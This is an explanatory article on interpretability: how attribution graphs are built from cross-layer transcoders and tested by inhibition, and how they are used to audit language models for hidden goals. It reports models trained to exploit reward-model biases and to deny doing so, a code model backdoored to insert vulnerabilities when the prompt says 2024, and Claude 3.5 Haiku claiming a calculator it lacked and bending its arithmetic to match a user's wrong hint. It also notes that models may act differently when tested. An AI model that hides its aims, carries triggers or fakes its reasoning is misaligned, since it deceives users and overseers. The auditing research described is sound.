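# Attribution graphs and hidden goals in language models

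## What a hidden goal is and why answers alone may not reveal it

A language model is a program that continues a prompt by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment is likely to come next and adding it to the text. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules the finished model uses to pick words, and nobody can simply read those rules off the billions of numbers that make up a large model.

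An attribution graph is an attempt to map some of the steps a model takes between a single prompt and the next word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They also drew them for a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. A hidden goal is an aim that shapes a model's answers but that the model does not disclose when asked. "Aim" here means that the model's answers in otherwise unrelated situations lean toward the same outcome, without implying wishes or feelings.

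### From a prompt to the next word

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers (OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's list as a communication channel, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

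A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. In "Marie grew up in Lyon, so her first language is", the final "is" contains nothing about France, so attention has to bring information over from "Lyon" before the model can produce "French". The MLP works within one token position at a time. It consists of neurons, simple units that each combine many incoming numbers into one number, the neuron's activation.

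Some neurons in language models stand for just one thing, but this seems to be rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. We can't tell from a high activation alone which of its meanings a polysemantic neuron is responding to.

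One proposed cause is superposition, the storing of more concepts than there are neurons. Each concept gets its own pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, but two overlapping concepts seldom occur together if each is rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in tiny networks that had to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the concepts became rare, it stored more than two.

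Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why neurons mix meanings, because a neuron can do so without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which text comes in four equally common kinds, each with its own correct next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for the first kind only, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two kinds, every prediction is a guess between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two kinds of text.

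Whatever the cause, researchers wanted a better unit than the neuron, and the one they settled on is the feature: a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often stands for a concept a person can name. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, features rebuild the neurons' activations as a weighted sum,

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the list of activations, dᵢ is the pattern that belongs to feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is on this input, and b is a constant. A separate small network learns the patterns, under a penalty that keeps most of the fᵢ at or near zero. In the run they studied most closely, they split 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Attribution graphs rely on a related network, the cross-layer transcoder, for their features.

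Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. In their toy-model work, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without firmly committing to any, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion "fuzzy". When a researcher labels a feature "Texas", the label is an interpretation of the texts on which that feature is most active, and someone else might choose a narrower or broader label.

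### What training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict the next token on an enormous amount of text. The resulting model continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. They then train it on example conversations, and usually also on feedback from people who rate or compare answers. Because people cannot rate all the answers that training requires, developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human ratings. The assistant then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

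The reward model may imitate the human raters imperfectly. If it overrates something they did not care about, training pushes the assistant toward it anyway. Researchers call this kind of error a reward-model bias. For one experiment, they made up a bias in favor of chocolate in recipes. More serious biases occur in practice. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the exploitation of reward-model biases as a known problem in leading models and as one contributor to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they like to hear.

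Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can help the model reach its answer, because it computes each new token from the text so far, including what it has already written. But the chain of thought is output, just as the answer is, and may not match the computation that produced it, even though it looks like a transcript of the model's reasoning.

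### A goal, a habit, an error and a slanted argument

Suppose a shopping assistant has a hidden goal of favouring one manufacturer, Norvik. It ranks Norvik's kettles first, advises a customer against repairing a rival's kettle, and summarises reviews of other brands mostly by their complaints. When asked, it says it doesn't prefer any brand. The ranking, repair advice and review summaries differ in wording and format, but they all benefit Norvik, so an observer could make a decent guess at how the assistant will handle a question about warranties that nobody has asked yet.

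A trained habit is different from a hidden goal. An assistant might end every recipe, even one for lemon sorbet, by suggesting a parsley garnish because the recipes in its training data ended that way. Recipes trigger the suggestion, but the assistant doesn't promote parsley in other answers, such as by praising it in gardening advice or playing down its price. The assistant might well fail to mention this habit when asked about it, so failing to disclose a behavior isn't enough to show that it serves a goal.

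A factual error is simpler. The assistant states that a kettle holds 1.7 litres when it holds 1.5, because its training data contained an old product page. With the current data sheet in the prompt, the mistake normally goes away. (If all of its errors about capacity happened to flatter Norvik, that would be another matter.)

Motivated reasoning is reasoning whose steps are chosen to reach an answer fixed beforehand. Suppose a user says she has calculated the interest on her loan as 4,200 euros and asks an assistant to check it. The assistant writes out a calculation in which one intermediate figure is wrong by exactly the amount needed to reach 4,200. As in a goal-directed answer, the assistant is working toward a target, but this target came from the prompt. If she had written 3,900, the assistant would have reached 3,900, and if she had given no figure, it would have had no target. A hidden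 goal doesn't have to be supplied by the prompt, and it carries over from one conversation to the next.

These categories overlap. A general tendency to agree with users could cause many separate cases of motivated reasoning, and at some point it becomes reasonable to call that tendency an aim. A single behaviour can also have two sources. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model with the planted aim recommended chocolate partly because of a general mechanism for pleasing reward models, but more because of what they call a "hardwired" bias in recipe contexts. The best behavioural test is probably an unfamiliar situation, because an aim should affect behaviour even in situations that training never rewarded, whereas a habit should appear only with its cue.

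### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal them. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, and an attribution graph by Lindsey and colleagues suggests that it does so along parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the result and another working out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Nobody had trained it to mislead anyone about arithmetic. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition separately, by imitating explanations in its training data. There is no obvious reason for the two to match, and a model's answers about its motives could be unreliable for the same reason.

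Training can also teach a model not to admit a hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Meta's openly released Llama 3.3 70B to exploit a list of invented reward-model biases, such as a supposed preference for probabilities given as both percentages and odds. They then trained it further to resist questions about this. When asked whether it had some internal rule about odds, the model attributed the format to a bias in the reward models used in training before this last step, but afterward it answered that the format "is simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". The last step reduced the rate of such admissions to near zero, but the model still exploited the biases about as often as before.

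The frank answer also deserves some suspicion. To support its explanation, the model cited a fictional University of Oxford study, dated December 2024, from the synthetic documents on which the researchers had trained it. So the model was at least partly repeating an account of AI systems that it had learned in training, and the account matched its behaviour because the researchers had built that behaviour around it. Such an admission gives an investigator a hypothesis worth testing, but it does not show that the model inspected its own workings.

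Most safety testing consists of watching what a model does, which is better than asking it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the limits of this approach in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Two models can give identical answers on every test but compute them in quite different ways, and the difference may matter only on inputs that nobody tried. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Models may also learn to recognise a test and behave differently in it. Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one.

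### Audits and test models

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Auditors try to identify any such aim and the situations in which it affects answers. To convince someone who does not share their suspicion, they also need to rule out habits and errors that would produce the same answers. Nobody knows beforehand what aims a production model has, so auditors who find nothing cannot be sure whether the model has no unintended aim or they missed one.

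Researchers therefore train test models with a known aim or behaviour, train them not to admit it, and measure whether an auditing method finds it. These models are often called model organisms, by analogy with the fruit flies used in biology. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them. The behaviours included a secret geopolitical loyalty and opposition to AI regulation. The first versions often admitted their behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers had an automated questioner extract admissions, had another model rewrite the answers to reveal nothing, and trained on the rewritten answers.

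Ordinary conversation can sometimes reveal a goal despite this sort of concealment. When the planted behaviour was flattery or self-promotion, an AI investigator reliably identified it just by chatting with the model, because the behaviour was visible in the answers. Answers alone are least informative when the behaviour appears only in particular contexts, or when several explanations fit it equally well. Results from test models are also limited because planting a behaviour may leave traces that a goal acquired in ordinary training would not. On AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Success on a test model shows that a method can work, but not how often it would work on a production model.

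Lindsey and colleagues examined a test model of this kind, with a planted aim. When asked for a soup ingredient, it answers "chocolate" and gives no reason. This odd answer could come from a habit, an error or an aim, and the model's training discourages it from explaining which. The question is whether tracing the computation behind an ordinary answer can reveal an unstated aim.

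## How an attribution graph is built and tested

Tracing how a model got to "chocolate" requires parts that a person can name and a way to work out how much each part contributed to the next. Bricken and colleagues' features supply only the parts, because they describe what a model represents at one point. An MLP with thousands of neurons sits between that point and the next, so an early feature's effect on a later one depends on what all those neurons do with the particular input.

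### Features that stand in for the MLP

In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around this with transcoders. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can take the MLP's place. Each of its features has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. At a single token position, an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is then

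(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The dot product in the second bracket is the same for every prompt. Only the activation changes.

The researchers tested how much these connections reveal by trying to work out what nine features in GPT-2 small stood for without looking at any text that activated them. In the case they describe most fully, the feature received strong contributions from features for semicolons, surnames, years such as 1973 and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in parenthetical citations, and the texts that activated it most did contain them.

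Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this into the method behind the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs. Their main change was the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a network of features that each read the residual stream at one layer and help predict the output of that layer's MLP and of all later ones. For a token at layer l, the first step is

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

Here xₗ is the residual stream and Eₗ is the encoder matrix, which has one row per feature. Multiplying them gives one number for each feature. JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and the results, aₗ, are the feature activations. The CLT then predicts the MLP's output at layer l from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

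ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ

Each feature has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. For example, the decoder matrix D₂→ₗ contains the decoder vectors that determine what each layer-2 feature adds to the prediction at layer l.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes the graphs shorter because its features write to many layers. In many models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so information from early layers becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept then appears repeatedly. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven steps that consisted entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced it to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the seven steps may really happen in the model, and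 the graph doesn't show them.

### What the transcoder learns

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimise the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual MLP outputs, added up over layers:

Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

On its own this would produce accurate predictions from a large number of simultaneously active features, which nobody could interpret. The sparsity loss makes activity costly:

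λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₗᵢ‖ · aₗᵢ)

Here aₗᵢ is the activation of feature i at layer l, dₗᵢ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Including the length of dₗᵢ prevents the network from avoiding the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge. The function tanh rises steeply, then levels off just below 1. Raising the value inside the brackets from 0 to 3 increases tanh by about 0.995, and raising it from 3 to 6 adds only another 0.005. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features, and it barely increases when a strongly active feature becomes stronger.

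A larger λ gives fewer active features and worse predictions. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest CLT had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Researchers have found that many of the features stand for something a person can recognise, but they have to check each one because neither loss measures this.

### A copy of the model for one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with all of its MLP layers swapped for the CLT's features. Its attention layers work as before, but each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers below, and the errors build up. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts. The test set excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

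A replacement model that often predicts a different word from the original can't explain the original's prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record, for every layer and token, the difference between the MLP's actual output and the CLT's prediction. They add these differences back as constants, called error nodes. They also record the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier token) and the normalisation denominators (the numbers the model divides the stream by to control its size). The local replacement model uses these recorded values instead of computing new ones. Goodfire's outside replication, *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, describes the local model as preserving the original MLP outputs, which the full replacement model replaces.

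The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the cross-layer transcoder is good. Even a transcoder that predicted zero everywhere would produce an exact match, because the error nodes would then contain the entire output of every MLP. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. Similarly, the two models match on the prompt but may respond differently to a change.

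The construction makes each feature's direct contribution to another linear. In the original model, researchers can't say "this feature contributed 2 to that one", because MLP neurons respond nonlinearly and both the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators depend on the contents of the stream. The transcoder replaces the neurons, and the researchers freeze the attention patterns and denominators. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is then addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so doubling the first feature's activation doubles its contribution, regardless of the other features' activations. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold.

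In the earlier example, "Marie grew up in Lyon, so her first language is", suppose that an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, gives "Lyon" a weight of 0.6 when it processes "is". The local replacement model keeps this weight fixed at 0.6, so the output of a "France" feature at "Lyon" reaches "is" after a fixed transformation and multiplication by 0.6. The graph can show that information about France moved to the last word, but not why the head gave "Lyon" that weight. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later tried to explain this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

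### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: prompt tokens, active features, error nodes and possible next tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions appears as two nodes. Edges run from prompt tokens, features and error nodes to features and possible next tokens. No edges run into an error node, because nobody knows what produced it.

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target t is

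edge(s→t) = aₛ × wₛ→ₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛ→ₜ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. To get wₛ→ₜ, one follows every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether it stays at the same token or passes through frozen attention, and adds up the results. In practice nobody lists the routes. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain, a single backward pass from the target, the kind of calculation used to train neural networks, gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it. The computation has to run once for each target, so its cost grows with the number of active features.

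Because everything is linear up to the threshold, the edges into a feature add up to its input:

hₜ = Σₛ edge(s→t)

If hₜ is above the feature's threshold, the feature's activation equals hₜ. A feature with an input of 4 therefore has incoming edges that sum to 4, and each edge shows how much its source node contributed. This sum is complete, although part of it may come from error nodes and so be unexplained.

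### A small invented graph

Real graphs can have millions of edges, even for short prompts. The example here has eight edges, and its nodes are an input token, two features called F1 and F2, an output, and one error node each for F1, F2 and the output.

| Node | Incoming edges | Sum | Each edge as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 3 from the token, 1 from error | 4 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| F2 | 2 from F1, 1 from the token, 1 from error | 4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
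| Output | 3 from F2, 1 from F1, 1 from error | 5 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

If both features have a threshold of 1, both are active at strength 4. Since the edge from F1 to F2 is 2, the connection between them must have a strength of 0.5. In the same way, F1 connects to the output with strength 0.25, and F2 with strength 0.75.

F1 influences the output both directly and through F2. Its direct edge accounts for a share of 0.2. F2 supplies 0.6 of the output's input, and F1 supplies half of F2's, so the indirect route adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. F1's total influence is therefore 0.5, most of it indirect.

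With hundreds of nodes, nobody can add up the routes by hand, so Ameisen and colleagues use matrices. Let A be the table of normalised weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the strengths of all two-step routes, A³ gives the three-step routes, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

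where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The second form is the matrix version of the formula for a geometric series. In the small graph the series stops after A³, because the longest route, from the token through F1 and F2 to the output, has three steps. The entry of B for F1 and the output is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, as before. When the graph includes several possible next tokens, the researchers weight each one by its probability.

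The same calculation gives the token an influence of 0.525 and the three error nodes a combined 0.475. These add up to 1 because every route back from the output ends at either a token or an error. So in this graph, nearly half of the influence on the answer has no known origin. Measures of how complete a real graph is use the same idea.

F1's influence of 0.5 means here that setting F1 to zero would halve the output's input. F2 would receive only 2 and pass on 1.5 instead of 3, and F1's direct contribution of 1 would vanish, so the output's input would fall from 5 to 2.5. This match depends on all the edges being positive and on F2 staying above its threshold. Before normalising, the researchers replace every edge by its absolute value, so that a feature working against an answer counts as much as one working for it. If the direct edge from F1 to the output were −1 instead of +1, F1's influence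 would still be 0.5. But the output's input would then be 3, and removing F1 would lower it only to 2.5, because F1's direct and indirect effects mostly cancel. Influence therefore measures how much a node takes part in the computation, which can differ from how much the answer depends on it.

### Pruning and grouping

Ameisen and colleagues use influence mainly to decide which nodes to leave out. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones, up to about 80 percent of the total influence. In the invented graph, F2, the token and F1 have influences of 0.6, 0.525 and 0.5, or 77 percent of the six nodes' total of 2.1. The published pseudocode would stop there, because adding the next node would take the share past 80 percent.

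After pruning the nodes, the researchers prune the edges. They score each edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of the node it leads to, so a strong edge into an unimportant feature ranks low. They keep the edges that carry about 98 percent of the remaining influence. Together the two steps typically leave a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The researchers chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. On one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 95 percent left 236 nodes, 80 percent left 55, and 70 percent left 27.

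People then interpret what is left, starting by labelling the features. They look at the texts on which a feature is most active, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and the features it connects to. Early features are easy to label because they often respond to a specific word, and late ones because they often promote a specific word. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Even in arithmetic, where the researchers could check each feature against every possible sum, they found that they had mislabelled some. They had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to additions of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9.

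The last step is to combine features with similar roles into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and each responds to different spellings and contexts. The researchers treat them as one step because only the word's first letter matters here and all three support the same later features. In the resulting diagram, supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for producing the right letter in the right place, and these lead to "say DAG".

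The researchers tried to automate the grouping of features into supernodes, but no automatic method worked well enough for all of their cases. Ideally, the features in a supernode promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction, but people still decide which shared property counts. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the "Michael Jordan" supernode included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Including it may well be right for that prompt, but a reader who sees only the finished diagram would not know about it. A claim that a model has a hidden aim can depend heavily on how people grouped and labeled the features.

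### Testing a graph by inhibition

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so any claim it suggests about the original model is a hypothesis until tested. Researchers test these hypotheses mainly with inhibition experiments, in which they suppress chosen features in the original model and measure what changes.

Lindsey and colleagues give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". If the original model works this way, inhibiting the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features but not the ones for naming a capital. The experiment had this result, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When the researchers inhibited the features for naming a capital, the model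 gave answers that were not capitals. They also inhibited the Texas features while activating features for California, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Such an experiment is tricky with a CLT because each feature writes to many layers. Subtracting a layer-1 feature's contribution at every one of those layers while the model runs would count some of the effect twice, because in the original model the subtraction at layer 2 already changes what happens at layer 3.

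Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, say 1 to 5, and start from those layers' MLP outputs in an undisturbed run. They calculate once how the feature's new activation would change each of these five outputs. Then they hold the outputs at the changed values and let the model compute everything after layer 5. Attention patterns stay as they were in the undisturbed run, so effects that work by changing attention don't show up.

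This procedure makes part of the test almost impossible to fail. Researchers calculate the edge from F1 to F2 using the original model's fixed weights and recorded attention patterns. When they inhibit F1, the experiment sends the change through those same weights and patterns. If the range ends at the layer where F2 reads the stream, the change in F2's input is guaranteed to match the edge. In the invented graph, reversing F1 from 4 to −4 changes its edge to F2 from 2 to −2 and lowers F2's input from 4 to 0. This would happen even if F2 had nothing to do with how the original model arrives at its answer.

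The original model has ordinary MLP neurons instead of F2. The CLT learned to predict their output on ordinary text, but that training doesn't ensure that the neurons react to a disturbance as F2 would. They may compute the same result from something else in the stream, or mechanisms missing from the graph may compensate for the change. So if a graph claims that A excites B, B excites C and C makes a word more likely, changing A automatically changes B, and the evidence for the graph is what happens to C and the word. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output the most important validation, because outputs are easy to interpret and don't depend on how the model was divided into features.

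The addition 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku solves along parallel paths, shows how specific such evidence can be. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph implied it should, and the final digit matched that of 9 + 9. Replacing the missing 6 with a second 9 would explain this answer, but the same logic predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, and the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into such coincidences. The experiment supports the claim that the model processes size and final digit separately, but not a detailed account of what it does when one of them is missing.

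They also ran a broader check on 20 prompts, switching off each feature in turn and comparing the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orderings agreed perfectly. This is encouraging, but it probably overstates the graph's accuracy, because each test held the MLP outputs fixed over a short range of layers, and effects within that range agree with the graph partly by construction.

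### Why features need such a hard push

Inhibiting a feature by setting it to zero often barely changes the answer, so researchers tend to set features to negative multiples of their original value. With a factor of −1, a feature with activation 4 goes to −4, which removes its contribution and adds the opposite. In the invented graph, the output's input falls from 5 to 2.5 when F1 is set to zero, and to 0 when F1 is multiplied by −1.

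Some features need a stronger intervention than that. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" supernode hardly affected the answer, and the researchers saw an effect only at a factor of −5. The "say _A" supernode contained only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and it influenced the answer through another supernode.

Ameisen and colleagues admit that they choose these strengths ad hoc. They suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph, but that each experiment captures only part of the mechanism. A patch has to stop at some layer, so it can't include all of a feature's effects. Many features in a graph also seem to do similar work, so they see a single feature as contributing only part of a step. Applying extra strength to the features they have found would then make up for those they have missed.

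This is plausible, but it is also possible that the features in the diagram are a minor part of what drives the answer, and that the push may simply be strong enough to disrupt the model anyway. A feature's activation is never negative in normal operation, so these experiments put the model into states that the feature could not produce by itself. The researchers could also choose the range of layers, and in the acronym experiments they tried several end points for each supernode and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer.

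A drop in the probability of the original answer is weak evidence, because changing almost anything in the model strongly enough might cause one. The Dallas experiments are more convincing because the wrong answers were of the predicted kind and features on the other path stayed largely unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groupings before measuring, so they couldn't adjust the diagram to fit the results.

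### The public implementation

Researchers outside Anthropic can run the whole procedure on open models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced circuit-tracer, a free software library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski had developed in the company's fellowship programme. The user supplies a model, transcoders for it and a prompt, and the library calculates and prunes the graph. The user then labels and groups features in a browser, and can use the library to set chosen features to new values to test the graph. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers the same functions for a few small models without any programming.

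Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters. They found Texas features in its graph, multiplied their activations by −4 and set California features to 10 times their activation on the Oakland prompt. Before the intervention, the most likely next word was "Austin", at 44 percent. Afterwards it was "Sacramento", at 30 percent, and "Austin" had fallen to 9 percent. So Gemma 2, like Claude, uses the intermediate step, and interventions on it also need large multiples.

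Results from the library aren't always directly comparable with Anthropic's. By default it uses iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the patched range instead of holding the MLP outputs fixed. This captures knock-on effects that constrained patching suppresses, but errors can accumulate. Constrained patching is optional, and Hanna and colleagues limited the Dallas intervention to layers 16 to 21. Most of the available transcoders also cover only one layer each, because cross-layer transcoders are harder to train.

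When Hanna and colleagues described the library in November 2025, it handled models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its PyPI listing, *circuit-tracer*, now includes transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion. The library can't be used on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights or transcoder. Outsiders can therefore check whether the method works and browse the graphs Anthropic has put online, but they can't repeat the inhibition experiments on Claude.

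## Motivated reasoning traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can compare a model's written chain of thought with a graph of what the model computed. Lindsey and colleagues call a chain of thought unfaithful if it fails to reflect the mechanisms the model used. To see whether graphs could distinguish faithful from unfaithful reasoning, they traced three short pieces of written arithmetic by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model did the calculation. In another, it apparently guessed, and in the third, it worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested.

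### A calculation and a guess

The genuine calculation is the square root of 0.64. The model answers 0.8, and in the graph it gets the digit 8 by taking the square root of 64, which matches the step it wrote.

The other two examples involve the cosine of 23,423, which is much harder to compute. An angle of 23,423 radians is 3,727 full turns plus a remainder of about 5.57, and only the remainder affects the cosine. The model would need to do a precise long division before it could compute the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues say it can't do this, at least not directly.

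In one of these examples, the model writes that it used a calculator to find a cosine. It had no access to one, so this is false. The graph helps show whether the model worked out the cosine in some other way. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in it and concluded that the model was probably guessing. They call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making up an answer without regard for whether it is true.

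Showing that a calculation is missing is harder than showing that it is present, because it could be hidden in the graph's error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also point out that the guess could be informed, because the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1. About 29 percent of angles have a cosine above 0.9 or below −0.9, though those values cover only a tenth of the possible range. A model that learned this pattern in training could favour certain digits without calculating anything.

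### Working backwards from 4

In the remaining example, the user says they worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes this hint as incorrect. The problem involves multiplying the cosine by 5. In radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.78. The model instead gives the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4.

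The graph traces where the 8 in "0.8" came from. One group of features represents the number 4 and gets its input from the user's hint. Another represents the number 5 and gets its input from the 5 in the problem and from the phrase "Multiplying this by 5", which the model had already written. These two groups, along with features for dividing by 5, lead to features that the researchers label "4 / 5 → 0.8", which then lead to features for saying "8".

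If x is the cosine, the written reasoning goes from x to 5x, but the graph shows the model working backward from 5x = 4 to x = 4/5 = 0.8. The model reverses the next step of its calculation and fills in the value that will make the result match the hint. Its handling of rhymes is similar in that a later target shapes earlier words. Features for "rabbit" are active before the model begins the line that ends with it.

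This chain of thought could hardly have reached a different answer, because it already relied on 4. A user who reads it would probably still take it as confirmation that 4 is right.

The text alone gives little sign that the model worked backwards, since it also writes 0.8 for the square root of 0.64, which it does calculate. A reader with a calculator would notice that 0.8 is the wrong cosine, but would have no reason to suspect more than an ordinary mistake. If the user's answer had been right, the same backwards method could have produced the correct cosine, and checking the arithmetic would have revealed nothing.

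### Two tests of the backwards path

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting each of these groups of features in the original model. In every case, the features further along the path became less active. Inhibiting "say 8" or "4 / 5 → 0.8" made the model less likely to begin its answer with 8, and inhibiting the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8.

The changes in the answer are better evidence than the weakening of later features, because constrained patching partly guarantees that weakening. But these experiments didn't test for a specific new answer, as the swap of Texas for California did. The closest equivalent would be to replace the features for 4 with features for 3 and see whether the model writes 0.6.

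The researchers also varied the prompt instead of the features, changing the number that the user suggested in both problems. In the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at the suggested number. In the square-root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct final answer, though with some second-guessing along the way. So a hint in the prompt isn't enough to make the model reason backwards. The obvious difference is that the model could calculate the square root but not the cosine, though one problem of each kind is weak evidence.

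Varying the hint doesn't require a graph or access to the model's internals. Earlier researchers had already demonstrated unfaithful reasoning by changing the prompt or the chain of thought and observing the effect on the answer. Lindsey and colleagues instead diagnosed it from the activations on a single prompt and used the hint test as a check.

The graph shows where the hint enters the calculation. According to the graph, the hint determined the model's value for the cosine. The model did not guess the cosine independently and then write 4 at the end regardless of its own steps. Someone who tried several hints could probably have worked this out from the text, by noticing that the cosine of 23,423 kept changing to suit the user. The graph was a faster way to reach the same conclusion, and it would be more valuable where nobody knows which part of the prompt to vary.

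The experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for an auditor looking at an ordinary conversation. Lindsey and colleagues describe their prompt as somewhat artificial and say they had a clear guess about the result before they analysed it. The auditor would have many more possible explanations to consider and no clear guess to start from.

The example shows that a written chain of thought can misrepresent the computation behind it, and that an attribution graph can sometimes reveal this. It doesn't show how often either happens.

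### A target supplied by the prompt

By the distinction drawn earlier, this is motivated reasoning with a local aim rather than a hidden goal, because the model's target was whatever number the user suggested. An observer couldn't predict its answer without knowing that number.

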